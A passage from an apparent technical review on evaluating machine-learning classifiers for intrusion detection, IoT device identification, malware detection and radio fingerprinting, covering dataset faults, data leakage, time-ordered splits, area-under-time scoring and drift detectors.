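| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 at every stage, and only the scores for each class showed a problem. The botnet class makes up 0.07% of the original flows, so a forest that missed all of them would lose less than 0.001 in accuracy.

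Joining the leftovers made the botnet score worse. Engelen and colleagues concluded that the forest had been recognising the leftovers, which differed between attack tools in details such as header length. The large gains came in the second stage, when they counted the "attempted" flows as benign. Those gains are real for a program that looks for attacks in progress, but they come partly from moving the hardest flows out of the attack classes. The results for the smallest classes are weak evidence, since the test set had only three SQL injection flows.

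Corrections need checking too. The published table gives 447,362 "attempted" flows, exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared in the first stage. The attack classes shrank by only about 9,100 flows in total, so 447,362 looks like a mistake.

Pekar and Jozsa also found records in two corrected versions with more than 100 FIN or RST flags (RST ends a connection abruptly), although a normal connection needs only a few. They point out that commercial flow exporters usually close a flow at the first FIN or RST, so the repaired tool follows the TCP standard but not common practice. They published two further versions, one with flows closed on these flags and one without. Operators should train on records made with the same rule that their own network's exporter uses.

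Their random forest scored highly on all five versions they tested, flawed or not. These scores do not show that the faults are harmless, because a random split puts artefacts from the same tool into both the training and test sets, where a classifier can rely on them. The faults would start to matter when the classifier was used on traffic from a different exporter.

A short artificial recording is an easy way to test any extraction tool. A researcher can open one connection, send a known number of packets, close it normally and work out the correct features by hand. The original CICFlowMeter would have returned two flows for this connection. Rerunning the tool on the same file after each update would also show whether the update changed the features.

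### Features that give the class away

Some features identify the recording instead of the device's behaviour. Kostas and Kostas advise removing hardware and IP addresses, along with numbers specific to one connection, such as source ports and TCP sequence numbers. Sequence numbers start at a random value and count upwards, so packets from one connection have similar numbers. If those packets are split between the training and test sets, a decision tree can learn that numbers in a certain range mean "plug", which won't help it recognise the plug's next connection.

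Researchers must also remove checksums, because the sender calculates them partly from the addresses. A neural network that reads raw bytes receives all of these values unless researchers blank them out first.

Timestamps are just as risky when each class was active at a different time. Flood and colleagues retested CADE, a program that detects kinds of traffic absent from its training data, on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. Each attack in that dataset took place in a short period, and CADE's inputs included the timestamp. When the timestamp was removed, F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.05 for infiltration attacks and from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing over SSH (a remote login service). On a corrected version of the data, infiltration still scored above 0.99 without the timestamp, but SSH password guessing scored 0.50 with it and 0 without it. Both wrong labels and the timestamp had distorted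 the original results.

Flood and colleagues also trained a separate forest on each feature to see whether one feature was enough to identify a class. In the 2018 data, one setting from the start of a TCP connection identified the Hulk attack almost perfectly. In the 2017 data, a forest trained on the same feature missed every Hulk flow. The feature reflected how the test network was set up rather than how the attack worked.

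A feature that is enough on its own to classify a device may be legitimate. A smart plug that contacts its maker's domain will probably do so in any home. The number of IP addresses it contacts is less safe because, as Kostas and colleagues note, it depends on the network the device has joined. For each such feature, the researcher should ask whether it would have the same value in someone else's house.

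### A stability benchmark for year-long data

These checks examine a collection at one moment. A long collection also needs a check for changes in how it was made. Soukup and colleagues built such a check and tried it on CESNET-TLS-Year22, a year of encrypted traffic from the Czech research network. They trained a classifier on the first week and compared each feature in later periods with that week.

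For the data as a whole they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match another. For single classes, which had fewer than a thousand flows a day, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They combined the results into one number:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the measured change in feature i and wᵢ is the importance of that feature to the classifier, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose three features have changed by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, and their weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.027, while a plain average would be 0.11. An alarm set at 0.05 would go off only for the plain average, because of a feature that the classifier hardly uses.

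| Method | Alarms, frozen classifier | Alarms, retrained classifier | Mean F1, frozen | Mean F1, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by importance | 191 | 33 | 0.546 | 0.857 |
| Unweighted | 335 | 28 | 0.546 | 0.856 |

The unweighted method raised almost one alarm a day over the year for the frozen classifier. Weighting removed 43% of these alarms but made no real difference to accuracy after retraining.

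The benchmark also showed that the features that changed most were the sizes of the first and fourth packets of a connection and the direction of the fourth. Soukup and colleagues attribute the changes that recurred every few months to new certificates, which servers send in those early packets. Of 159 classes, 83 changed at least once. When they removed the 28 classes that changed most often, the mean F1 of the retrained classifier rose to 0.91, partly because removing the hardest classes makes the task easier. They report 163 remaining classes, which would make 191 with the 28 removed, so anyone reusing the split should recount the classes.

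The number of classes that changed on the same day helps to separate a measurement fault from a real change. The sharp drop in March affected most classes at once, and Soukup and colleagues attribute it to changes in the monitoring infrastructure. Hynek and colleagues similarly trace the year's steepest drop to the exporter update of 9 March. A service that changed its servers would mainly affect its own class. In a device test bed, a shift in the packet sizes of all 41 devices on one day would point to the recorder, while a shift in three devices from one maker would point to an update to those devices. The pattern alone isn't proof, since a large provider such as Google can change many services in the same week. The log of changes to the recording software is needed to confirm the cause.

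The benchmark missed some declines. Between May and July, F1 fell while S changed little, possibly because the method compares each feature separately. Suppose that half of a device's flows have a small request and a large reply, and the other half have a large request and a small reply. After an update, both are small in half of the flows and both are large in the other half. Each feature still has the same distribution, so S is zero, but a classifier that relied on the combination will fail. Soukup and colleagues tried a test that compares all features jointly, but it did not help on their data.

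### Rerunning published methods

Sound data are of little use if nobody can repeat the analysis. Maali and colleagues selected 14 papers that identify devices with machine learning and rebuilt the methods from ten, but the other four did not describe their feature extraction in enough detail. The table shows the nine methods for which Maali and colleagues list scores.

| Main features (method) | Published score | AUCPR in the rebuilt version |
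|---|---|---|
| Flow size, flags, ports, address (LightGBM) | 0.96 AUCPR | 0.88 |
| Packet and byte counts (LightGBM) | 0.98 AUCPR | 0.90 |
| Ports, domains, ciphers, timing (random forest) | 0.99 accuracy | 0.87 |
| Bytes sent (random forest) | 0.95 F-score | 0.89 |
| Packet header fields (LSTM) | 0.95 precision | 0.78 |
| Connection fields (LSTM) | 0.82 F-score | 0.76 |
| Packet length and timing (LSTM) | 0.99 accuracy | 0.67 |
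| Flow statistics (convolutional network) | 0.99 accuracy | 0.68 |
| Domain lookups (TF-IDF) | 0.99 partial AUC | 0.80 |

Only the first two rows compare scores on the same measure, and in both the score falls by 0.08. The other rows compare AUCPR with a different measure, such as accuracy. Accuracy can be high simply because one device sends most of the traffic, so the same classifier could have an accuracy of 0.99 and an AUCPR of 0.87.

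The data also differ, because some of the original datasets were private and Maali and colleagues ran the methods on traffic from their own laboratories. A lower score may mean that the published one was too high, that the new devices were harder to tell apart, or that the rebuilt version was worse. Released code did not solve this, as the gaps between published and rebuilt scores are widest for the two methods in the table that they ran from the original code, the third LSTM and the convolutional network.

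Released code helped Maali and colleagues find a serious error in an earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues, which had concluded that random forests could identify devices across six public datasets. Maali and colleagues ran the code and wrote to Ahmed and colleagues, who sent a sample configuration. The function that loaded the data returned an empty test set whatever the settings, and the program then tested on the training data. Maali and colleagues could not reconcile the paper's claims with the code, so they left the study out.

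A researcher can catch this error in minutes by shuffling the device names before running the whole program. Nothing then links a flow to its name, so the score should drop to the level of guessing. A forest tested on its own training data would still score highly, because it would have memorised the shuffled names.

### Data leakage

The loading error is an example of data leakage, in which a classifier gets information during a test that it would not have in use, so its score is too high. Leakage takes several forms, and each needs its own check.

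| Form of leakage | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The same flows in both sets | A program tests on its training data | Number every flow and compare the two lists |
| Related flows in both sets | Packets from one connection on both sides of the split | Assign whole connections or recordings to one set |
| A feature that stands in for the label | A timestamp, when each attack had its own hour | Train on one feature at a time |
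| Knowledge of the test data | Choosing features or settings by their test score | Make all choices on a third set of data |
| Knowledge of the future | Training on flows newer than the test flows | Use a time-ordered split |

Kostas and colleagues consider leakage the main reason results in device identification are hard to reproduce. Their example is a study in which port, sequence and acknowledgement numbers were used as features and the data were split without regard to connections.

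Balancing the classes can also cause leakage. A common method creates artificial flows for a rare device by taking values between those of two real flows. Suppose a researcher adds 180 artificial flows to a plug's 20 real ones, then puts a random 30% in the test set. The test set will contain about 60 plug flows, about 54 of them artificial, and many of those will lie between two real flows the classifier trained on. Kostas and Kostas therefore insist on splitting first and adding artificial flows only to the training set.

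Leaving out difficult devices raises the score, much as leakage does. Kostas and colleagues found one study that scored only ten of its 14 devices and another that used 23 of the 27 in the Aalto collection. The results should include every device in the data, or the paper should explain each omission.

### Trying a method on new data

A method can pass all these checks and still work well only on the data it was developed on. External validation tests it on data not used to develop it. Kostas and colleagues did this for IoTDevID, their method for identifying devices from single packets. IoTDevID assigns a name to each packet, then groups the packets by hardware address and gives each group its most common name. If one address is the most common address for several names, as happens with a hub, its packets keep their individual names.

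The method had reached an F1 of 0.861 on the Aalto data, which Kostas and colleagues used to develop it, and 0.937 on a second collection. On CIC-IoT-22 it reached 0.925 for 31 device classes, with both training and test data from periods of active use. Without the grouping step, F1 was 0.842. The study's best F1, 0.999, came from training on active use and testing on idle traffic, but the researchers warn that idle traffic is too uniform to be a realistic test.

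Kostas and colleagues kept the 30 features they had chosen earlier but trained new classifiers on the new data. The result supports the choice of features and the grouping step, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained in one laboratory would work in another. They also validated their own method, and an independent team might prepare the data differently. Some of those choices affect the scores. For example, CIC-IoT-22 has no active recordings of a D-Link water sensor, so they copied in its idle data. The sensor's perfect "active" score therefore comes from idle traffic.

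They also trained on one day and tested on another, for 1,036 pairs of days with the same devices. F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. It was generally higher for days close together and dropped sharply on some dates around a national holiday. Testing on a single pair of days could therefore have made the method look strong or weak, depending on the pair.

### What to release

Researchers could repair CICIDS2017 because its makers had published the packets. With only the flow features, nobody could have rejoined the split connections. The labels were harder to repair because the labelling rules were not public. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, had to work out the rules from the data, and they urge everyone who publishes a dataset to release the labelling code.

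| Item | What to include | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or minimally processed data | Packets where privacy allows, otherwise unfiltered flow records | Faults that nobody can repair |
| Timestamps | Exact times, in a column separate from the features | Splits that ignore time, or classifiers that learn the date |
| Version log | Firmware, exporter and network changes, with dates | A new exporter that looks like drift |
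| Extraction and labelling code | The program, its version and every setting | Methods that others cannot rebuild |
| Fixed splits | The number of every flow in each set | Overlap, and scores from different test sets |
| Random seeds | The seed and score of every run, not only the best | A lucky run presented as typical |
| Software environment | Library versions, ideally in a container that runs as it is | Code that stops working when a library changes |
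| Known faults | Date, affected records and suggested repair | Every user finding a different subset of the errors |

Liu and colleagues' instructions for the 2018 data are a good model for the last row. They list the file to delete, the two programs that repair and reorder the packets, and the time limits to use when building flows.

Each corrected version of a dataset also needs its own name. At least six versions of CICIDS2017 now exist, counting the original, so two papers that report a score "on CICIDS2017" may have used different flows and labels. Publishing a version number and a checksum for each file would let readers confirm which data a score is based on.

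Privacy concerns will often prevent a team from publishing packets from real homes, but the team can still release a short recording from its own laboratory, along with the exact features its code should produce from it. Others can then check that they have rebuilt the extraction correctly before applying it to their own data.

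## Splitting by time and scoring the decline

With sound data, a researcher still has to choose which examples to train on and which to keep for the test, and a bad choice can double the score. Malware researchers studied this early, because archives of dated apps let them split the same data in many ways. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, noted that Android malware detectors had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 and blamed much of that success on unrealistic splits. They proposed three rules:

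- **Time order:** the researcher uses a time-ordered split.
- **Same period:** in each test window, such as a month, the examples of all classes come from that month.
- **Realistic shares:** each class makes up about the same proportion of the test set as it does in use.

A time-ordered split can still break the rules on periods and shares.

### What happens when a split breaks the rules

Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published detectors on several splits of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin is a linear classifier whose features are the permissions, function calls and similar items in an app's files. MaMaDroid is a random forest whose features describe which functions call which. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in a longer journal version, also titled *TESSERACT*, and replaced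 MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

The table gives F1 for the malicious class, with a tenth of the apps malicious in both the training and test sets.

| Split | Drebin, 2014–16 | MaMaDroid, 2014–16 | Drebin, 2014–18 | DeepDrebin, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Some test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
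| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts a relative of each test app in the training set. An operator has no relatives to train on when a new family first appears next year. On the 2014–16 data, MaMaDroid scored 0.83 with the random split, more than twice its score with all three rules applied.

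When benign and malicious apps come from different years, a classifier can learn to recognise the year. For example, if all the recent apps in the training set are benign, a call to a function that Android introduced in 2016 looks like a sign of safety. Mixing the periods raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 on the shorter data set but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the longer one. Because the error can go in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount afterwards can't correct it. A device test bed would have the same problem if it recorded plugs in spring and cameras in autumn, with a new flow exporter installed in between.

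F1 depends on class shares, as precision did in Baygin's two groups. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 20% of benign ones. If 10% of 10,000 apps are malicious, it flags 950 malicious and 1,800 benign apps, so precision is 35% and F1 is 0.51. If 90% are malicious, it flags 8,550 malicious and 200 benign apps, and F1 rises to 0.96 with the same detector. Drebin showed a similar difference on the 2014–16 data. After training on a set that was 90% malicious, it scored an F1 of 0.45 on a realistic test set and 0.94 on one that was 90% malicious. Both tests kept time order.

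The rule on shares applies only to the test set, so a researcher may train on any mix chosen using only training data. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on eight months of 2014, compared several mixes on the remaining four months, and retrained on the whole year. For MaMaDroid, this led to a training set that was half malware, which raised the classifier's average monthly F1 over the next two years from 0.32 to 0.53.

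Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues used 10%. Device identification has no comparable figure because the mix of devices varies between homes, and one may have five cameras while another has none. A researcher can instead measure how often the classifier assigns each label to each device's flows, then use those rates to calculate precision for several plausible homes.

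Time order and the same-period rule also depend on correct dates. Windows programs carry a compilation timestamp, which anyone can alter. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared this timestamp with the date on which each of 2.9 million files first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The two dates often disagreed, about as much for benign files as for malicious ones. Some legitimate build tools, for example, replace the timestamp so that the same code always produces an identical file.

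Raff and Kapoor then trained models to estimate the VirusTotal date from the file. The errors spanned a large part of the 64-week collection, and none of the models could put the files in a useful order. A researcher without access to the VirusTotal dates therefore cannot rebuild them from the files. Even a VirusTotal date only shows the latest a file can have first appeared, because antivirus companies may see a file 100 days before VirusTotal does. A test bed avoids the problem if its recorder's clock is right.

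### Area under time

A test over many windows produces many scores, and a comparison of classifiers is easier with one number. Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT) for scores f(1) to f(N), one per window:

AUT = [ (f(1) + f(2))/2 + (f(2) + f(3))/2 + … + (f(N−1) + f(N))/2 ] / (N − 1)

To calculate the AUT, average each pair of neighbouring scores, then average the results. The AUT ranges from 0 to 1 if the underlying score does, as with F1 or AUCPR. On the 2014–18 apps, Drebin's AUT for monthly F1 was 0.50 over four years, compared with 0.85 for the random split.

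The formula assumes that the windows are evenly spaced, but Maali and colleagues tested at uneven intervals over a year. The random forest that collapsed in their test scored 0.87 after one, two and three weeks, then 0.83, 0.80, 0.29 and 0.37 after one, three, six and twelve months.

| Interval | Length | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 weeks | 7 days | 0.870 |
| 2 to 3 weeks | 7 days | 0.870 |
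| 3 weeks to 1 month | 9 days | 0.850 |
| 1 to 3 months | 61 days | 0.815 |
| 3 to 6 months | 91 days | 0.545 |
| 6 to 12 months | 183 days | 0.330 |

The formula gives the plain average of the last column, which is 0.71. Weighting each interval by its length gives 0.50. The first three intervals cover 23 of the 358 days but count for half of the plain average, while the last covers more than half of the time and counts for a sixth. An operator who ran this forest for a year would have seen an average score much closer to 0.50.

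Weighting by length assumes that the score fell in a straight line between measurements, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. The weighted average is about 0.44 if the forest failed the day after the three-month test, and about 0.57 if it failed the day before the six-month test. Equal windows with no gaps between them remove most of this uncertainty.

Pendlebury and colleagues advise using the shortest time window that still holds enough examples, with 1,000 as a rule of thumb, which for them meant one month. A tenth of their apps were malicious, so a window of 1,000 apps has about 100 malicious ones. If the true recall is 60%, chance moves the measured recall by about five points either way from month to month. Flows from one device are often near-copies of each other, so 1,000 flows carry less information than 1,000 different apps.

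Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, provide some further support for fixed windows. They tested whether bigger changes in a decision tree's rules from one window to the next went with bigger losses of accuracy, using both fixed windows and windows chosen by clustering the data. Only one setup, with fixed two-month windows, gave the expected relationship for every pair of malware families.

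### What to report besides the average

Two classifiers with the same AUT can suit different uses. If one scores 0.60 in all 12 months of a test and another scores 0.90 for the first six months and 0.30 for the last six, both have an AUT of 0.60. An operator who needs a score of at least 0.80 and can replace the classifier every six months should choose the second.

Kan and colleagues therefore also calculated the area over shorter stretches of their four-year test.

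| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The neural network was ahead of Drebin only in the second year, and its lead disappeared with two more years of data. In the earlier experiment, which ended after two years, it had scored 0.64 to Drebin's 0.58, and Pendlebury and colleagues had suggested that its features might age more slowly.

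The worst window should appear next to the average. Drebin's area was 0.50 over the four years but 0.14 in the last three months of 2018, so a user who knew only the four-year figure would have expected much better performance in those months.

Many operators will care most about how long a classifier stays above a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.75, the forest in the year-long test lasted between three and six months. The estimate can't be narrower because nobody measured it in between. The researcher should fix the minimum before the test, along with a rule for brief dips, such as counting a failure only after two consecutive windows below the minimum. If a classifier never falls below the minimum in a 12-month test, it has lasted at least 12 months, and the researcher should not average it in as exactly 12.

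The results should also include scores for each class, with the number of test examples in each window. In device identification, a device may send nothing for weeks, which leaves its F1 undefined. If the researcher drops that device from the average, macro F1 can rise just because a device that is hard to identify was switched off.

Training from a single start date gives one sample of how a classifier ages, and that date may have been lucky. With 24 months of data, three months of training and 12 months of testing, a researcher can start in any of the first ten months and report the spread of the ten results. Because the test periods overlap, the ten results are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments, but they would show whether a good result depended on a lucky start date. Repeating the training with different random seeds is no substitute, because every run is then tested on the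 same sequence of changes.

### Results on LAMDA and its successor

LAMDA, the Android collection of Haque and colleagues, provides one of the longest tests of a frozen classifier. It has 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, 369,906 of them malicious. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a later collection by the same group, which covers the same years with 858,859 apps and adds records of what each app does when it runs and a map of its function calls. The table shows F1 for LightGBM, the boosted decision trees also used in the year-long device test, using features from the apps' files alone.

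| Collection | Near the training data | Further away | Furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA (Haque and colleagues) | 0.975 | 0.595 (2016–17) | 0.472 (2018–25) |
| McNdroid (Kamol and colleagues) | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |

Both collections show a large fall in scores, but the averages hide differences between years. The LAMDA classifier was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. Its average score for 2016–17 is 0.595, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across years and repeated runs. Repeated runs barely differed on the months near the training data. If they also barely differed in 2016–17, the score must have been roughly 0.87 in 2016 and 0.32 in 2017. Scores then recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022 and dropped again from 2023 to 2024.

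The late drop in F1 is partly caused by the shrinking share of malicious apps. LAMDA has only 7,892 malicious apps from 2023, 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. From 2018 onward, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of benign apps on average. At that rate, it would raise about 580 false alarms on the 44,640 benign apps from 2025, so F1 would be only about 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious apps. The share of malicious apps missed is a fairer measure because it does not depend on the class mix. It rose from 1.7% near the training data to 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% in 2018–25, so the change in class mix does not explain the whole decline.

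A detector's false positives can also increase over time. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that a method that keeps learning from newly labelled apps flagged more and more benign LAMDA apps as malicious after 2017. It missed almost no malware, so reporting only missed malware would have hidden the problem.

LAMDA may understate the loss because Haque and colleagues appear to have built its feature list from the training portions of every year, so apps from the test years helped decide which features the classifier could use. Kamol and colleagues built the feature list for McNdroid from 2013 alone, which keeps time order. This might explain part of the lower scores in the second row, though the apps also differ. They kept only apps for which all three kinds of analysis succeeded, which cut about 1.5 million apps to 858,859.

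McNdroid also shows why a single metric is not enough. F1 fell from 0.916 to 0.357, but AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.840. The classifier still ranked most malicious apps above most benign ones, so some of the drop in F1 probably came from a decision threshold that no longer suited the classifier's scores, as on the upgraded mammography machines.

Combining the three kinds of features raised F1 in the furthest period from 0.357 to 0.479. However, Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each classifier and period. An operator would have to choose a combination before seeing those results, so they could expect a smaller gain.

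### Results on EMBER2024

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) found almost no decline over a much shorter time. Their collection has 3,238,315 files in six formats, mostly Windows programs, which VirusTotal first received between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. They took the same number of files each week, half of them malicious, trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. AUCPR was 0.997 out of a maximum of 1, so any decline was at most 0.003.

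Two harder tests gave lower scores. AUCPR was 0.899 on 2,709 test files from 75 malware families absent from the training data, and 0.572 on the "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first.

Malicious files made up half of the main test, 0.9% of the new-family test and 2% of the challenge test, so these AUCPR figures are not directly comparable. Some of the fall from 0.997 to 0.899 would have happened even if the new families were no harder to recognise. The challenge files must be harder than the new families, since the classifier scored much lower on them even though a larger share were malicious. The challenge test is weak evidence of decline over time, though, because Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period.

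A classifier that scores well on a balanced test can also raise many false alarms in use. One of Joyce's classifiers caught 94.5% of malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of benign ones. If one in a hundred new files were malicious, about half of its alarms would be false.

The Windows test covered twelve weeks and LAMDA covers eleven years of Android apps, so the contrast between them does not show that Windows malware changes slowly. Kan and colleagues ran a longer test on 403,730 Windows files from the older EMBER collections of 2017 and 2018. They trained on three months of files, and the AUT for F1 over the next 21 months was 0.80. The score fell in January 2018, but harder malware had deliberately been put into the 2018 edition of EMBER, which could account for much of that fall. Kan and colleagues also tested a detector of malicious PDF files, which had an AUT of 0.97 over ten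 weeks in 2012. They suggest that PDF attacks are easier to recognise, or that ten weeks was too short for drift to show.

WILDS (2021) and Wild-Time (2022) are general benchmarks that gathered data sets, such as satellite images, that shift between places or years. AnoShift (2022), an anomaly detection benchmark, divided its data into periods near to and far from the training data in time, and Haque and colleagues copied that design for LAMDA.

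### Testing the drift detectors

A drift detector is a program that raises an alarm when the data, or a classifier's errors, seem to have changed. Detectors are difficult to test on real data because the exact time of a change is usually unknown. Researchers often use artificial data, in which they choose when the change happens, but artificial changes may be unlike real ones.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tests detectors on real data in which the time of each change is known. The method shuffles a data set to remove any existing drift, introduces a change at a random point, and repeats this many times. The change can be sudden or gradual, and it might swap two labels, scramble a feature, alter the class shares or filter the data by a feature's values. An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the change starts and no more than a fixed number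 of examples after it ends.

Iovine and colleagues use a similar window but treat repeated alarms differently. Suppose a stream of 40,000 flows contains four sudden changes, and a detector has a window of 1,000 flows to detect each one. It detects three, after 200 flows on average, and keeps raising alarms, so that 12 fall inside the windows and two fall outside. The table gives the scores for this invented record under both sets of rules.

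| Measure | *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* | Iovine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes found | Recall 12/13 = 92%; episode recall 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Trust in alarms | Precision 12/14 = 86% | False share 2/5 = 40% |
| False alarms per 10,000 flows | 0.5 | Not part of the scheme |
| Delay, as a share of the limit | 200/1,000 = 0.2 | 200/1,000 = 0.2 |
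| Combined score | F1 = 0.89 | 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36 |

Ordinary precision and recall count every alarm inside a window as a success, so repeated alarms for the same change raise a detector's score. Episode recall counts each change once. Iovine and colleagues ignore repeated alarms, which is fairer to an operator who will investigate each change only once. Either combined score is hard to interpret without its component scores.

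The delay measure has a flaw for gradual changes. The framework with injected changes measures delay from the start of a change and divides it by the limit, which is supposed to give a number between 0 and 1. But the limit is counted from the end of the change. If a change lasts from flow 10,000 to flow 12,000 and the limit is 1,000, an alarm at flow 12,500 counts as correct but has a delay of 2.5.

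Shuffling also removes daily and weekly cycles from the data. Home traffic rises in the evening and at weekends, and a detector may mistake those cycles for drift, so a detector tested on shuffled data will probably raise fewer false alarms than it would on a router.

A detector's rank can also depend on the classifier it monitors. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors that track a classifier's errors on one artificial stream. DDM ranked first when the errors came from a simple probabilistic classifier and last when they came from a decision tree. To compare detectors on equal terms, the researchers replaced the classifier with a plain table of recent examples that makes the same kind of errors for every detector. An operator still has to test a detector with the classifier in use.

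Tuning a detector on the test data would inflate its score, as it would for a classifier. To avoid this, the framework with injected changes tunes each detector on all of its data sets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every data set. Across 14 detectors and seven data sets, tuned settings clearly beat the defaults, and SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best. Iovine and colleagues left ten detectors at their default settings because, they argue, most users do the same. Their ranking therefore suits someone who will use a detector without tuning it, but it may underrate detectors with poor defaults.

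Both frameworks also contain far more changes than a home does, which lowers the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a detector catches every change and raises one false alarm every 30 days. On a benchmark with a change every ten days, a quarter of its alarms are false. In a house where the only device gets an update every 120 days, four out of five are false. The daily false-alarm rate is the same in both places, so an operator should ask for that rate and multiply it by the number of devices.

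## Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

An operator who sees a falling score or a drift alarm knows that something has changed, but not whether it was the devices, the network or the recording equipment. The right repair depends on the cause. Retraining on recent traffic makes sense after a firmware update. If a faulty recorder is dropping packets, retraining only fits the classifier to the fault, and the score will fall again once someone replaces the recorder.

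### A wrong diagnosis in radio identification

Radio fingerprinting means recognising an individual transmitter, even among units of the same model, by small manufacturing flaws that distort its signal. Classifiers did this well when the training and test data came from one continuous recording, but accuracy fell by about 0.5 when they came from different days. Al-Shawabka and colleagues, for example, saw this drop with 20 transmitters. Most researchers blamed the radio channel, meaning everything that affects a signal between the two antennas, such as reflections from walls or a person walking past.

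AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, suspected a simpler cause, switching the radios off and on between recordings (the power cycle). They used seven software-defined radios, which do in software and reprogrammable chips what older radios do in fixed circuits. One radio received while the other six took turns transmitting. For two of their three sets of recordings, they connected the transmitter to the receiver with a coaxial cable, which removes nearly all channel effects. They then trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition neural network, to identify the transmitter.

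| Recordings | Link | Radios between recordings | Accuracy on raw signal samples | Accuracy on images of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 of five minutes, over three days | Cable | Switched off and on | About 0.5 (0.3 to 0.6) | Above 0.9 with five training runs |
| 6 of three days each | Cable | Never switched off during a recording | About 1 | – |
| 72 of five minutes, over four days | Wireless, 10 metres | Switched off and on | About 0.45 | 0.6 to 0.85 |

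Guessing among six transmitters would give an accuracy of about 0.17. The classifier still failed after a power cycle when the signal was sent over a cable, which has almost no channel effects. Without a power cycle, it was nearly perfect over three days, so time alone did little harm. In the largest cable test, accuracy was poor even though the training data included the recordings made just before and just after the test recording.

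The last column shows a partial remedy. AlHazbi and colleagues counted how many of each 100,000 signal samples fell into each cell of a 224 × 224 grid and gave the network the resulting picture, which averages out much of the noise. This raised accuracy on the wireless link from about 0.45 to 0.85, but the gain depended on training data from many power cycles. Extra recordings did not help the classifier that used raw samples. Its results also varied widely, and some single tests scored above 0.8, so a researcher who ran only one test could have reported a success.

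The cable experiment also has weaknesses. AlHazbi and colleagues switched off both ends, so they could not tell whether the transmitter or the receiver was responsible. They also recorded the three-day sessions at about a quarter of the usual sampling rate. More seriously, each transmitter had only one three-day session. A classifier could score close to 1 by recognising the session, for instance from the receiver's state at startup, much as a classifier of mobile apps can recognise a recording instead of an app. The experiment is good evidence that a restart changes the recorded signal, but weaker evidence that the classifier was recognising the transmitter's hardware when there was no restart.

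*Shifting Signatures* (Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2025) found that reloading the transmitter's firmware also changed the fingerprint, even without a loss of power. The radio model tested had several fingerprints, which fell into groups with shared features. *Beyond Static Signatures* (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2026) found that some units switched between two persistent states when the configuration of their reprogrammable chips was reloaded. The changes disappeared when the researchers synchronised the transmitter and receiver with an external signal, so they attribute the changes to leftover phase and timing errors rather than to any change in the hardware.

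Within a few years, researchers shifted their suspicion from the channel to the power cycle, then to the firmware reload, and then to synchronisation. Each explanation fitted the data available at the time. Other explanations may still apply, since a radio also cools while it is off. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) treats temperature as a separate cause of lost accuracy and proposes a method that improves results when temperature changes.

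### Changing one thing at a time

The cable experiment was informative because it removed the channel but kept the power cycle. Researchers who study home devices rarely have that much control. *PingPong* (2019) describes a way to detect events, such as a plug switching on, from the lengths of the packets that a device exchanges. Some of these patterns changed between two sets of recordings made on the same test bed, with the same user accounts but different firmware. *PingPong* concludes that firmware was "probably" the cause. That caution is justified because the recordings were also made on different dates, so the makers' servers or phone apps may have changed too.

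A laboratory with two identical devices can do better by updating one and holding the other back. Suppose it owns two cameras of the same model, records both for a month, installs an update on camera A only, and records both for another month. A frozen classifier then gives these invented results:

| Camera | Recall before | Recall after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
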